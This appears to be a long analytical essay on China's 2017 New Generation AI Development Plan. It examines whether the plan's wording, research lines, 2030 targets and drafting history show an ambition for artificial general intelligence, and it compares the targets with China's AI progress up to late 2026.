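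Context can clarify what 通用人工智能 (general AI) means in practice. In December 2023, Inner Mongolia held a contest in innovative applications of 通用人工智能, which attracted more than 120 companies and was accompanied by the launch of a centre for combining general AI with industry. The organisers almost certainly meant large models that firms could already use, since companies cannot apply AGI before it exists. The Jamestown Foundation article nevertheless lists the contest as a step towards AGI.

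The topics listed alongside the 2017 phrase support both readings. Deep reasoning and creative AI are abilities that people associate with human minds, and they would belong in a programme for AGI. Methods that combine data with stored knowledge, and decision-making with incomplete information, are useful in almost any AI system. None of the topics is tied to a single industry or task, which favours reading 通用 here as "broad". The 2017 phrase also calls for mathematical models and theories, and mentions general AI only as their subject. China's 2026 five-year plan, as quoted in the LessWrong thread, treats general AI as a goal and calls for exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence".

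On balance, "general-purpose AI" is the safer translation of the 2017 phrase, because nothing around it refers to a human standard. This is a fairly weak judgement of probability, since eighteen characters in a list leave little room for signs that AGI was meant, and a scientist who hoped for human-level machines could have written the same words. An earlier paper by the same scientist explaining them would be better evidence than anything in the plan.

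## The eight lines of basic research

Box 1 of the Plan groups more than forty topics, including one on general AI, into eight lines of basic research. The main text above the box divides these lines into two tiers. Five had clear practical uses and were expected to upgrade existing AI. The other three were frontier research that "may trigger" a change of paradigm.

| Line | Tier | Capability sought | What success would change |
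|---|---|---|---|
| Big-data intelligence | Applied | Getting from data to knowledge and from knowledge to decisions | Could widen an AI's range, if one model reasoned across many subjects |
| Cross-media perception | Applied | Taking in sight, sound and speech together in real surroundings | Improves one function, perception |
| Hybrid-augmented intelligence | Applied | Learning and thinking near or above the human level | Widens a machine's range only if the reasoning is in the machine |
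| Swarm intelligence | Applied | Solving problems with large groups connected online | Widens what a group can do |
| Autonomous coordination and decision-making | Applied | Unmanned vehicles and robots that act together | Improves one function, control |
| Advanced machine learning | Frontier | Learning that adapts, generalizes and can explain itself | Could widen an AI's range |
| Brain-inspired computing | Frontier | Encoding, remembering and reasoning as the brain does | Could widen an AI's range, or merely save energy |
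| Quantum intelligent computing | Frontier | Faster and more accurate machine learning | Speeds up existing methods |

The plan lists general AI in the applied tier, though it would seem to belong in the frontier tier. This placement fits a modest reading of "general AI", but it may only reflect which group of scientists proposed the topic.

A short paragraph after the two tiers covers exploratory work across disciplines, from neuroscience to economics. In it, China's State Council promises to support highly original research on which there is no consensus, and encourages scientists to explore freely. Almost anyone could have sought support on that basis, including someone with an unorthodox approach to general AI.

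### Data, perception, crowds and unmanned machines

In 2017 engineers gave computers knowledge mainly by training them on examples or by writing in facts and rules by hand. In the research line on big-data intelligence, scientists were to combine the two. Pan (2016), in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, justified this by noting that deep-learning models were hard to explain and to generalize. Pan, who later headed the plan's advisory committee, saw AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a Go champion in 2016, as an example of turning data into knowledge. He also cited DeepMind software that controlled 120 variables in a Google data centre and made it 15% more power-efficient. Both systems are narrow, but the line could have led to something broader if a single model had learned to reason across subjects, a possibility that relates to the box's topics on deep reasoning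 and general AI.

Cross-media perception combines text, images, sound and video, so that a machine can, for example, describe a film clip. Most of its topics concern seeing and hearing in natural surroundings. But Pan thought that linking language, sight and hearing was the key to association, design and the creation of knowledge. Chatbots that accept pictures and speech partly support his view, although better perception alone gives a system more information without improving its reasoning.

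For swarm intelligence, scientists were to study how to organise and reward large groups online, and how a group gains abilities that none of its members has. Pan's example was EyeWire, a game from Princeton University in which 165,000 volunteers from 145 countries helped map nerve cells in the retina. Such a system can take on many kinds of problems only because people supply the general intelligence.

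Autonomous coordination and decision-making covers unmanned vehicles, aircraft and robots that sense, plan and act together. Of the applied lines, it has the least to do with general AI. In arguing for this kind of work, Pan also argued against imitating living things. He noted that most robots modelled on animals had failed in use, including a four-legged "mechanical mule" that the US military tried, while unmanned vehicles and aircraft had developed rapidly.

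### Hybrid-augmented intelligence

Hybrid-augmented intelligence matters more, because the drafters wanted it to approach or exceed human intelligence. A survey from early 2017, *Hybrid-augmented intelligence* by Zheng, Liu and Ren, helps explain what they were asking for. It distinguishes systems that keep a person in the loop from those in which engineers build a model of human cognition into the machine and no person needs to be present.

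The survey names three elements of the second form, and the plan lists the same three:

- Intuitive reasoning is quick judgement that does not work through every possibility, as when a driver senses that a child is about to step into the road.
- A causal model represents what brings about what. A system that has one can predict the effect of an action it has never seen anyone take, whereas a system that has learned only correlations often cannot.
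- Memory and knowledge evolution cover recalling something from a partial cue and revising what the system knows as new facts come in.

All three would widen a machine's range by helping it cope with situations unlike those in its training data. This makes the line the most directly connected of the eight to general ability. Zheng and colleagues discussed narrower applications, namely self-driving cars and visual scene understanding.

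They wrote that the long-term goal of AI is to make machines learn and think like people, and the plan's sentence on human-level intelligence uses the same two verbs. But they wanted a hybrid because they held that no machine, however intelligent, could completely replace people, since human problems are too uncertain and open-ended. Under the heading of hybrid intelligence, Pan wrote that machines might surpass people in specialised fields but were unlikely to do so in general intelligence within the next 60 years. Both papers present the hybrid as a way around the limits of machines, which makes it less likely that the drafters expected a machine to reach the human level alone.

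Researchers elsewhere have used the idea in a similar way. *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems* (2021) draws on the survey to argue for hybrid systems that people control. In *Cognitive Architecture for Co-Evolutionary Hybrid Intelligence*, Krinkin and Shichkina (2022) doubted that anyone could build strong AI from data alone and proposed hybrid intelligence instead. Together, the papers show that someone can favour hybrid intelligence because they do not believe in AGI, though neither is evidence of what Chinese officials wanted.

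A 2021 talk by Wu Zhaohui, who later served as a vice minister of science and technology, supports a more radical reading of the 2017 plan's hybrid intelligence. In the talk, which Hannas and colleagues quote, Wu described a programme that would start from the brain, build a virtual one, and use brain-computer links to fuse the two with machine intelligence. He said that the plan's hybrid intelligence "originated from this understanding". His account deserves weight, but he gave it four years after the plan, and he directed a Zhejiang University centre for integrating brains and machines, so he had reason to trace the plan to his own speciality. Only one of the seven topics in the box mentions coordination between brains and machines.

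CSET took a middle position in 2020, writing that China's effort to "merge" human and artificial intelligence was partly figurative, as in AI that supports human decisions, and partly literal. It added that the effort was not unique to China. CSET's *Bibliometric Analysis of China's Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research* describes the literal sense as AI that copies features of human cognition until the two kinds of intelligence can no longer be distinguished, which would come close to AGI. The second form of hybrid intelligence is a step toward this, but a system with a causal model and a better memory could still fall far short of it.

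### The three frontier lines

Advanced machine learning has the longest list of topics, with nine. Four of them are ways to learn with less human labelling. Unsupervised learning finds patterns in unlabelled data, semi-supervised learning mixes a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones, active learning lets the system choose which examples a person should label, and small-sample learning uses very few examples. The list also includes deep reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error in pursuit of a reward. English readers may miss it because DigiChina translated it as "deep intensive learning". The remaining topics are statistical theory, reasoning under uncertainty, training spread over many computers, and learning that protects privacy.

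Several of these would help to build general AI, since a machine that needs thousands of labelled examples for every new task will never have a wide range. But they would help a hospital or a bank just as much, and learning that protects privacy has no particular connection with breadth. The list also omits transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned in one task to another, and continual learning, in which it takes on new tasks without forgetting old ones. Both were familiar subjects in 2017 and bear directly on range. The list ends in "etc.", and the main text calls for strong generalization, so the plan does not exclude such work.

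The argument that brain-inspired computing leads to general AI is that the human brain is the one system known to have general intelligence, so a good enough copy should have it too. Many Chinese researchers accept some version of this. When CSET surveyed two groups of them in 2020, 74% said that brain-inspired AI would lead to AGI, as did 83% of the specialists in the subject.

How far the argument applies to the plan depends on what "brain-inspired" means. CSET distinguishes three uses of the term in Chinese programmes. Some scientists run mathematical descriptions of real brain processes on computers. Others write ordinary algorithms and point out a resemblance to the brain. Still others call any AI brain-inspired because intelligence first arose in brains. The plan calls for theories of how the brain encodes, stores and processes information, which suggests the first and strictest use,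 but it also calls for "brain-inspired cognitive computing models", which could fit any of the three.

Brain-inspired computing also has practical appeal because brains use very little energy. In 2020 Zhejiang University and a provincial laboratory presented a computer with 792 brain-inspired chips that could imitate about 120 million nerve cells, roughly as many as a mouse has, while using 350 to 500 watts. This was an achievement in hardware, but it does not show that the machine can do what a mouse can.

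This line of research also predated the 2017 plan. According to NDU Press (2021), the publishing arm of the US National Defense University, China made brain science and cognition a top research priority in 2006 and approved a 15-year brain project in March 2016. That May, Xi publicly endorsed connectomics, the mapping of the brain's connections. Omitting a field with this much official backing would have been odd, so its inclusion shows little about what the drafters expected of AI.

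In quantum intelligent computing, scientists were to design machine-learning methods and processors that use quantum effects to calculate faster. Faster computers help with any kind of AI, narrow or general. Only one topic, the search for "quantum modes" in human cognition, is more closely linked to general intelligence, and it rests on a speculative idea about the brain that few neuroscientists accept.

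### A comparison with large language models

The plan's passage on big-data intelligence comes closest to anticipating how engineers would build today's general-purpose AI. It calls for breakthroughs in unsupervised learning and for data-driven "cognitive computing models" with natural language understanding at the core. A large language model fits this description fairly well. It learns mainly by predicting the next word in vast amounts of text. Nobody has to label the text, because the word that comes next is the answer, so researchers class the method as unsupervised or "self-supervised" learning. Developers then refine the model with human examples and feedback, often through reinforcement learning, which is also in Box 1.

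Putting language at the centre was a good guess in 2017, when many engineers treated it as one application among several, alongside vision and robotics. The plan hedged, however. The box puts images and graphics beside language at the core of cognitive computing, and the plan lists natural language processing again as the last of eight key technologies. That entry describes it in terms of grammar, concepts and semantic analysis, whereas a large language model learns grammar from text without anyone programming it in.

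A bigger difference is that the drafters wanted machines to turn data into knowledge first and then use the knowledge to make decisions. By knowledge they largely meant explicit knowledge, such as a knowledge graph, which is a network of stored facts about people, places and things. *Challenges and opportunities* (Zhuang, Wu and Chen, 2017), a paper on big-data intelligence from early that year, likewise described transforming big data into "structured knowledge". Large language models skip this step. What they learn from data is spread over billions of numerical settings, or parameters, that nobody can read like a list of facts. These models brought generality, but not the easily followed reasoning that the drafters had asked for.

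The plan also does not suggest that scale itself would bring generality. It calls for computing clusters for "large-scale training", a knowledge graph with billions of entities, and a national swarm intelligence system with tens of millions of participants. But it gives no size for a trained model, and it does not propose that a single larger model, trained on more text, would start to do tasks it had not been trained for. Few people anywhere expected this in July 2017. Google researchers had published the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, only a month earlier, and the most persuasive early evidence for scale came with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020.

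Pan's reading of history may have made the idea harder to see. He recalled that Japan had spent $850 million by 1992 on a "fifth-generation" computer with 1,000 processing units without solving the key technical problems. He concluded that software and new ideas should lead while hardware supports them. He also concluded from the failure of Cyc, an American attempt to enter all human common sense into a computer by hand, that machines should gather knowledge automatically, which was closer to what happened later.

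Chinese laboratories eventually connected scale with general AI, but CSET's examples date from 2021 and 2022. Baidu and the state-backed Pengcheng Laboratory built a model with 260 billion parameters that did well on 60 language tasks and could adapt to new ones with little labelled data. Alibaba's research academy described very large pre-trained models as a breakthrough on the way from weak to general AI. Wang Jinqiao of the Chinese Academy of Sciences credited GPT-3 with opening the way from specialised to general intelligence. On this evidence, the laboratories were persuaded by GPT-3, an American model, and the 2017 research agenda had little influence.

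### An AGI programme without the name

The plan could still have been a programme for AGI that bet on the wrong methods. CSET makes the best case for this. Its 2022 report sets out five ways in which someone might build advanced AI:

1. write algorithms that imitate intelligent behaviour
2. reverse-engineer a brain
3. rerun something like evolution inside a computer
4. build a kind of intelligence unlike the human one
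5. join people and machines through brain-computer interfaces

The eight lines cover at least the first, second and fifth approaches. Nobody knew in 2017 which would succeed, so a government that wanted general AI had good reason to back several at once. Hannas and colleagues argue that China still backs several. They cite a 2025 funding guide from the National Natural Science Foundation for a programme on "explainable and generalizable" AI, and describe it as a guide for AGI research. Those two adjectives closely match the goals the 2017 plan set for advanced machine learning.

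The strongest support for the case is the paper by Zhuang and colleagues. They wrote that AI was moving from systems built for one task towards "artificial general intelligence in a general context", and in their Chinese abstract they call this strong AI, a term the plan never uses. The paper covers the same line of research as the topic in Box 1, pairs data with knowledge in the same way, and came out about half a year before the plan. This makes it more likely that whoever wrote the topic had AGI in mind, even if "general-purpose AI" is the safer translation. But the paper's idea of AGI is fairly undemanding. They explain it in the abstract as the ability to learn from experience, and the Chinese text refers to "more general" AI, which is a matter of degree.

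The eight lines may instead be a broad survey of AI as scientists saw it in 2017, and much of CSET's evidence fits that reading equally well. The 2022 report defines general AI so broadly that almost any ambitious research plan would count as a plan for it. For example, it classes Xiamen University's work on machine vision, pattern recognition, cognitive science, hybrid intelligence and cross-media AI as "AGI precursors", a standard that a great many computer science departments would meet. CSET conceded that it had not found a "hot" AGI programme there, though it thought the university was moving back towards such research.

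CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* has a similar problem. It chose its search topics partly from writing on AGI, and those topics included artificial emotion and applications with a human in the loop. Chinese work on such topics may serve general AI, but its existence does not show that general AI was the purpose.

Human-like ability is also a poor sign of an AGI programme, because the founders of AI included it in their definition of the field. Pan gave their 1956 definition as the ability of machines to understand, think and learn in a similar way to people. DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* translates a report to officials that likewise describes AI's aim as developing "human-like intelligent machines". Any national survey of the subject would probably have contained similar language.

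An AGI programme would need an account of how its parts fit together in one system, and a way to test whether that system was becoming more general. The New Generation AI Development Plan provides neither. It also lists much that an AGI programme would not need, such as incentives for online crowds and the control of unmanned aircraft. Its summary of the theory that the major project should cover names the five applied lines and none of the frontier ones, although two of the frontier fields, brain-inspired and quantum computing, had their own national projects.

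Pan's article suggests that the eight lines are a survey rather than a strategy of trying many paths to AGI, though none of this rules out such a strategy, which would look much like a survey on paper. The article's five headings match the five applied lines, and Pan wrote that the goals of AI had changed from simulating human intelligence with a computer to building hybrid systems, crowd systems and complex systems such as intelligent cities. He wanted machine learning to become "more general", but as one improvement among several.

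Pan also co-authored the paper by Zhuang and colleagues. Within about half a year, he put his name both to AGI as a research direction and to the view that machines were unlikely to surpass people in general intelligence for 60 years. Someone who believed both could reasonably list general AI as a research topic and leave it out of the goals for 2030.

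## The targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030

China's State Council set out the plan's goals in three steps. The goals do not include general AI, so anyone who reads them as evidence of an AGI ambition has to infer it from other aims, mainly that of leading the world by 2030.

| | By 2020 | By 2025 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank sought | Overall in step with the world's advanced level; industry in the first group internationally | Some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | Theory, technology and applications at a world-leading level overall; "a major" or "the primary" world centre of AI innovation |
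| Scientific aim | Important progress in big-data, cross-media, swarm and hybrid intelligence and in autonomous systems | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; breakthroughs in AI that learns autonomously | Major breakthroughs in brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence |
| Core AI industry | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| Related industries | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |
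| Rules | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas | First system of laws, ethical norms and policies; ability to assess and control AI safety | A more complete system of laws, ethical norms and policies |

Only the industry targets have numbers. The plan does not define a breakthrough, so the agencies reporting on one would have to decide whether it had happened. The plan also does not define the boundary between the core industry and the related industries. Roughly, the core industry makes AI, and the related industries are those whose sales AI helps to raise.

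The scientific aim for 2025 can sound like AGI in English. In DigiChina's translation, "AI with autonomous learning ability achieves breakthroughs" and then seems to obtain research results by itself. Chinese goals of this kind often omit their subject, the country, so the aim was probably for China to make breakthroughs in such AI and produce leading research in many fields. AI can also learn autonomously without having broad ability. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games, but could only play Go.

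The plan's targets for 2030 include "major breakthroughs in brain-inspired intelligence, autonomous intelligence, hybrid intelligence, swarm intelligence". Elsewhere in the plan, "autonomous intelligence" refers mainly to driverless vehicles, drones and robots, though an English reader could take it to mean a machine with a mind of its own.

### What "world-leading" measures

"World-leading" describes where China stands among other countries. The Chinese phrase includes the word for "level" (水平), but that level depends on how far foreign competitors have got. The plan's opening assessment also uses the phrase for something China had already achieved, describing the country as "leading the world in voice recognition and visual recognition technologies". Both are narrow AI, so in the plan's usage a country can lead the world without having general AI.

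The 2030 goal depends on how China's AI compares with other countries', whereas a target for AGI would depend on what the machine could do, regardless of who else had one. China would meet the goal if nobody had built AGI by 2030 and Chinese chips, robots and medical software were the best available. It could still miss the goal if a Chinese laboratory built AGI in 2029, two years after an American one that had since moved far ahead.

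An AI model's ranking can change a lot even when its ability does not. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 on tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. By mid-September it was ninth, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). It fell because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released a run of new models.

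### "A major centre" or "the primary centre"

The 2030 goal that English writers quote most is for China to become 世界主要人工智能创新中心, literally "world main (or major) AI innovation centre". Chinese has no articles and usually does not mark the plural, so the phrase can mean either one of several major centres or the single most important one.

The plan uses 主要 ("main" or "major") in both senses elsewhere. AI was to become "the main driving force" of industrial upgrading by 2025, which suggests a single force. But the opening assessment refers to 世界主要发达国家, "the world's major developed countries", of which there are several. This phrase is the closer match because it starts with the same four characters. One of the supporting goals for 2030 is to have an "important impact" on international AI research, which would be an understatement if most of that research happened in China. Another is to occupy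 the "commanding heights" of the technology, which sounds more like "the main centre". On balance, "a major centre" seems slightly more likely, though a translator could defend either.

The weaker reading appeared first in English. On 21 July 2017, the day after the plan's release, *China announces goal of AI leadership by 2030*, an Associated Press report (Mcdonald, 2017), translated the phrase as "a principal world center". Eleven days later, DigiChina's translators rendered it as "the world's primary AI innovation center". An editor's note to the February 2018 essay by Triolo and Goodrich repeated DigiChina's wording and called the goal "attention-grabbing". The essay itself described the goal as a call to "lead the sector globally", and a table of policy documents described the plan as a roadmap for China to "dominate" the sector.

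"Lead" is fair, because the same sentence of the plan calls for a world-leading level overall, but "dominate" goes beyond anything in the goals. The essay was otherwise sober about China's prospects and dismissed as unfounded the reports that China had already overtaken the United States. Even a careful writer can apparently repeat the stronger reading unintentionally when summarising an English translation.

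### From a date for leadership to a date for AGI

Some readers take the 2030 date as a sign of when Beijing expected AGI. They reason that a government wouldn't set a date for leading in AI without some idea of when the decisive stage would come. If AI is heading towards AGI, they conclude, Beijing must have expected that stage around 2030.

Leadership in a technology is relative to other countries. A government can therefore aim to lead in 2030 without predicting how advanced the field will be by then, just as it can aim to have the world's best universities by that year.

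China's planning cycle could also explain the 2030 date, since 2020, 2025 and 2030 are the last years of three successive five-year plans. The State Council tied the 2020 step to China's entry into the ranks of "innovative countries" and to a "moderately prosperous society", and the 2030 step to a place at the front of those ranks. The major project belongs to a series called "Science and Technology Innovation 2030", which also includes projects on brain science, quantum computing, smart manufacturing and big data. Because all of these share the 2030 date, it is unlikely to have come from a forecast of AGI. The 15th Five-Year Plan mentions general AI and also runs to 2030, which makes it easy to assume that the 2017 plan's date referred to general AI too.

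The industry targets give a further reason for doubt. They imply annual growth in the core industry of about 22% between 2020 and 2025 and about 20% between 2025 and 2030. For related industries, the implied rate falls from 38% to 15%. Someone who expected human-level machines around 2030 would more likely have expected growth to speed up as that date approached. This is only moderate evidence, because the targets are minimums and the economic effects of a machine built in 2030 would mostly come later.

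Other Chinese technology plans of the period had similar dates and ambitions. Mcdonald compared the AI plan with Made in China 2025, a 2015 plan for the country to supply its own high-tech components and materials in ten industries, from information technology to pharmaceuticals. Triolo and Goodrich noted that the planning commission's three-year AI programme, issued in May 2016, already sought world-class AI companies. Deadlines for catching up or leading were therefore normal in Chinese industrial policy, including in fields with no prospect of anything like AGI.

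Target dates like these may be a poor guide to what will happen, as electric cars show. In 2009 Beijing announced that China would become a leader in electric cars, with sales of 5 million a year by 2020. By 2016 China had overtaken the United States as the largest market, but its sales were just over 300,000, about 6% of the target with four years left.

### Where the targets stood in late 2026

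By the end of 2026 China was close behind the leader in large AI models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures the gap in days between the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and closed models. For each open-weight model, it counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index from Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and its successor now had 368.

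The result depends somewhat on the dates chosen. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better model comes out. Moonshot had the model ready before it released the weights. On 26 October, 박 (2026) reported in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* that Kimi K3.1 Pro already ranked fourth overall on Artificial Analysis, three points behind the best American model. Raschka cautioned that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they keep private, so the true gap between the countries could be larger or smaller.

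China does lead among open-weight models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models, about three months further behind than China's Kimi. This fits the 2025 goal of reaching a world-leading level in "some" technologies better than the 2030 goal of leading overall.

Other tests have shown a wider gap. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own choice of tests had suggested about two months. CAISI included tests that are not public, which developers cannot prepare for. On one of these, which involves rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. In mathematics the two were within three points. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi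 K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models in cybersecurity.

CAISI belongs to a rival government, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, which is some protection against bias. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Such a percentage depends heavily on the scale of the index. The two scores in Raschka's comparison, for example, differ by about 8%, and neither percentage shows how long catching up would take. Epoch AI, a research group, found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026, but this compares release policies, and both groups include American models.

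All these measures concern large models, whereas the 2030 goal also covers theory and applications. Officials publish figures on use, such as the share of large Chinese manufacturers that apply AI, which has passed 30%. This figure shows progress, but ranking China would require the same figure for other countries.

The scientific aims are harder to check, but one official statement suggests that brain-inspired intelligence has not yet had its major breakthrough. In December 2026 Wei Wei, head of the industry ministry's science and technology department, said that the ministry would make early preparations for frontier technologies including brain-inspired intelligence, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). The rules have advanced more steadily. The ministry now applies measures for reviewing the ethics of AI work and has drawn up more than a hundred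 national and industry standards.

China passed its 2030 target for the size of the core AI industry five years early. Wei estimated that the core industry exceeded 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, three times that year's target (陈, 2026, *去年AI核心产业规模超万亿元，工信部：让更多智能好物摆上货架*). An institute under Wei's ministry put growth in 2025 at 40% (China Daily, 2026, *AI industry surpasses 1.2t yuan in '25*), which implies that the industry had already passed the 2025 target in 2024, at about 860 billion yuan. In November 2026, another ministry official estimated more than 750 billion yuan for the first half of that year (申, 2026, *工信部：今年上半年我国AI核心产业规模预计超7500亿元*).

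These figures come from the ministry that promotes the industry. The plan never defined the core industry, so a generous definition could account for part of the growth. In these announcements, officials also gave no total for related industries, for which the target is ten times larger.

China reached the 1 trillion yuan mark without AGI, so the target cannot have depended on it. The size of the overshoot also suggests that the drafters did not foresee the boom that followed ChatGPT. That would fit planners who saw AI as a fast-growing industry better than planners who expected human-level machines within 13 years. But agencies are reviewed against such targets, so they have good reason to choose ones they can beat. If the drafters set the figures low on purpose, the figures are weak evidence of what anyone expected of AI.

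## Who drafted the plan and where its wording came from

On 21 July 2017, the day after the plan's release, Li Meng, a vice minister of science and technology, told reporters how the plan came about. The State Council Information Office (2017) published the transcript. Li said that in July 2016 Xu Kuangdi, a metallurgist and former president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, had joined other academicians in proposing that China start a major national AI programme. The central leadership quickly accepted the proposal and decided on both a development plan and a major project.

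Vice premier Liu Yandong directed work on the plan. The science ministry, the planning commission and the Academy of Engineering drafted the text with other agencies, building on research that the academy had already organised. Several hundred experts from the two national academies, universities and companies took part. The Politburo Standing Committee and an executive meeting of the State Council then reviewed and passed the plan.

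Li says that scientists made the proposal and leaders accepted it. He had little reason to exaggerate the scientists' role, because Chinese officials usually give the top leader as much credit as they can, and Li began by praising Xi's attention to AI. But academicians tend to propose what they think leaders will welcome, and Xi had shown an interest in AI before July 2016.

### AlphaGo and the year of drafting

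AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, four months before the academicians' proposal. *关于发展我国人工智能技术与产业的建议* (2016), a set of proposals for Chinese AI in the journal *Science & Technology Review*, says that after the match scientists, businesspeople, Go players and the public were debating whether machines would surpass people. It dismisses talk of strong AI, the "singularity" and human extinction as sensational. It then discusses more practical matters, such as the boom that investors expected within two to five years and the place of AI in smart manufacturing, which was already a national priority. Pan wrote in the introduction to his 2016 article that the match had shocked much of the media.

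It is harder to say whether AlphaGo caused the plan. Li didn't mention it at the briefing, and some of the work may have begun earlier. Wu, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), a group that includes Pan, date the plan 2015–2030 in *Towards a new generation of artificial intelligence in China*. They say they were involved in various stages of the plan. Their abstract doesn't explain the starting date, which may refer to the Academy of Engineering's study "AI 2.0 in China", credited in their acknowledgements. If so, the scientists were at work before the match, and AlphaGo mainly helped get people to listen to them.

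Xi's interest also went back further. Zhejiang Online's *未来的15年到20年,将是人工智能的时代*, a 2016 interview, quotes Li Deyi, an academician who works on AI, recalling that Xi had discussed AI at the academicians' assemblies of 2014 and 2016 and had asked detailed questions about driverless cars at a 2015 internet conference. The remarks it attributes to Xi are about improving Chinese robots, winning as much of the market as possible, and changes in how people work and live. They are consistent with his seeing AI as an industrial technology, although a newspaper interview is not a complete record of his views.

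On 26 August 2016, after the July proposal, Tan Tieniu, a leading specialist in computer vision, publicly called for a plan to guide Chinese AI research for a decade or longer, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Expert Calls for Long-term Blueprint for China's AI Industry* (2016). By Li Meng's account, the leadership had already agreed to one. On 1 September the Academy of Engineering held the founding meeting of an expert committee. Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016) reports that the science ministry had commissioned the academy to write a medium- and long-term strategy for leading in AI by 2030. The notice, written in rough English, traces the work to an idea approved by "the governor of China", which probably means a national leader.

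The 2030 date was therefore already in the commission when the committee first met, so the experts probably did not arrive at it by estimating when machines would reach some level of ability.

The committee planned to work on big data, group intelligence, cross-media reasoning, hybrid intelligence, unmanned systems and new applications. Fudan's Professor Feng, who headed an institute for brain-inspired intelligence, joined the big data group, so it was not limited to specialists in data analysis. It is not known who wrote the topic on general AI, but it later appeared in the big data line of research, so this group is its most likely source if the division of labour lasted into 2017.

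The review by the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Party, gives the plan more weight than an ordinary State Council document. It shows that AI mattered to Xi and his closest colleagues. But Li did not say when the meeting took place, how long the members discussed the text, whether they asked for changes, or what they thought of its technical parts. An earlier draft or the academicians' July 2016 proposal would help, but neither appears to be public.

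The plan's opening sentence comes almost word for word from Xi. The State Council Information Office quotes Li as saying that Xi had repeatedly issued written instructions on AI. According to those instructions, AI would "profoundly change human social life and change the world" (深刻改变人类社会生活、改变世界), and China should seize the opportunity and get ahead in this high-tech field. The State Council's plan repeats the quoted Chinese phrase exactly.

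Tan later dated Xi's remark to July 2016, the month of the academicians' proposal. Chinese leaders often give such instructions by writing on documents submitted to them. Xi may have written this one on the proposal itself, in which case even his sentence could echo the scientists, but this is only a guess based on the dates.

Xi's instruction also bears on CSET's argument connecting the plan's "first-mover advantage" with machines that improve themselves. The plan's next sentence, about seizing a strategic opportunity and building that advantage, closely follows the rest of the instruction. As Li reported it, the instruction gives an ordinary reason for haste, that AI is an important high technology.

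### The plan beside the scientists' papers

Pan's article "Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0" gives the public version of the academy's thinking. He defined AI 2.0 as a new generation of AI based on a new information environment (the internet, sensors, mobile devices and big data) and on new goals set by social needs such as intelligent cities, medicine and manufacturing.

The article appeared in an issue dated 2016, but it cites a web page that Pan consulted on 10 December of that year, more than three months after the expert committee first met. The committee had already listed the plan's research lines in September, so the article is too late to be their original source. The article and the plan probably both draw on the academy's study. Early in 2017, the journal *Frontiers of Information Technology & Electronic Engineering* published a special issue on AI 2.0, with surveys of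 individual research lines. The survey of hybrid intelligence by Zheng and colleagues followed in the next issue.

| Wording in the plan | Closest earlier wording | How close |
|---|---|---|
| AI will profoundly change social life and the world | Xi's written instruction, as Li Meng quoted it | Nearly identical |
| Five priorities in the opening assessment, from big data to autonomous systems | Pan's five features of AI 2.0 | Same five, in the same order |
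| Combining "data-driven" and "knowledge-guided" methods (Box 1, item 1) | Chinese abstract by Zhuang and colleagues; also in Pan | Same Chinese phrase as in the abstract |
| Intuitive reasoning, causal models, memory and knowledge evolution | Zheng and colleagues | Nearly identical |
| Superhuman perception | A review of "human-like and transhuman perception" in the special issue | Same idea |
| Data-driven general AI mathematical models and theories | "More general" AI and "strong AI" in the abstract by Zhuang and colleagues | Partial |
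| Hybrid intelligence that approaches or exceeds the human level | Pan's remark about AI in some specialised fields | Similar words, different claim |
| Advanced machine learning, brain-inspired computing and quantum computing as separate lines | None among Pan's five lines or the committee's directions of September 2016 | No match |

*人工智能的回顾与展望* (Wu, Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2018), whose co-authors include Pan, Zheng and Li Deyi, describes the five priorities as shifts that mark AI's new stage, and cites Pan's article for them. The first shift is from knowledge that people write out by hand to knowledge that machines learn from big data. The plan's opening assessment gives only the second half of each shift, which is why it reads as a list of unconnected fields.

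Li Meng, a vice minister, relied on the same material when a television reporter asked him what was new about new-generation AI. He listed the five shifts in Pan's order, then said that the new AI could read, manage and recombine human knowledge and make suggestions about social problems, and that it surpassed the human brain in a growing number of specialised fields. All of this is in the closing pages of Pan's article, mostly in the same order.

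Li departed from Pan's English text on at least one point. Pan wrote of a shift from intelligent machines to "high-level human-machine collaboration and fusion", while Li spoke of fusion between people and machines and between brains and machines. This gives some support to Wu Zhaohui's later claim that the plan's hybrid intelligence grew out of work on linking brains and machines. But the addition is small, and it may already have been in a Chinese version of the academy's text.

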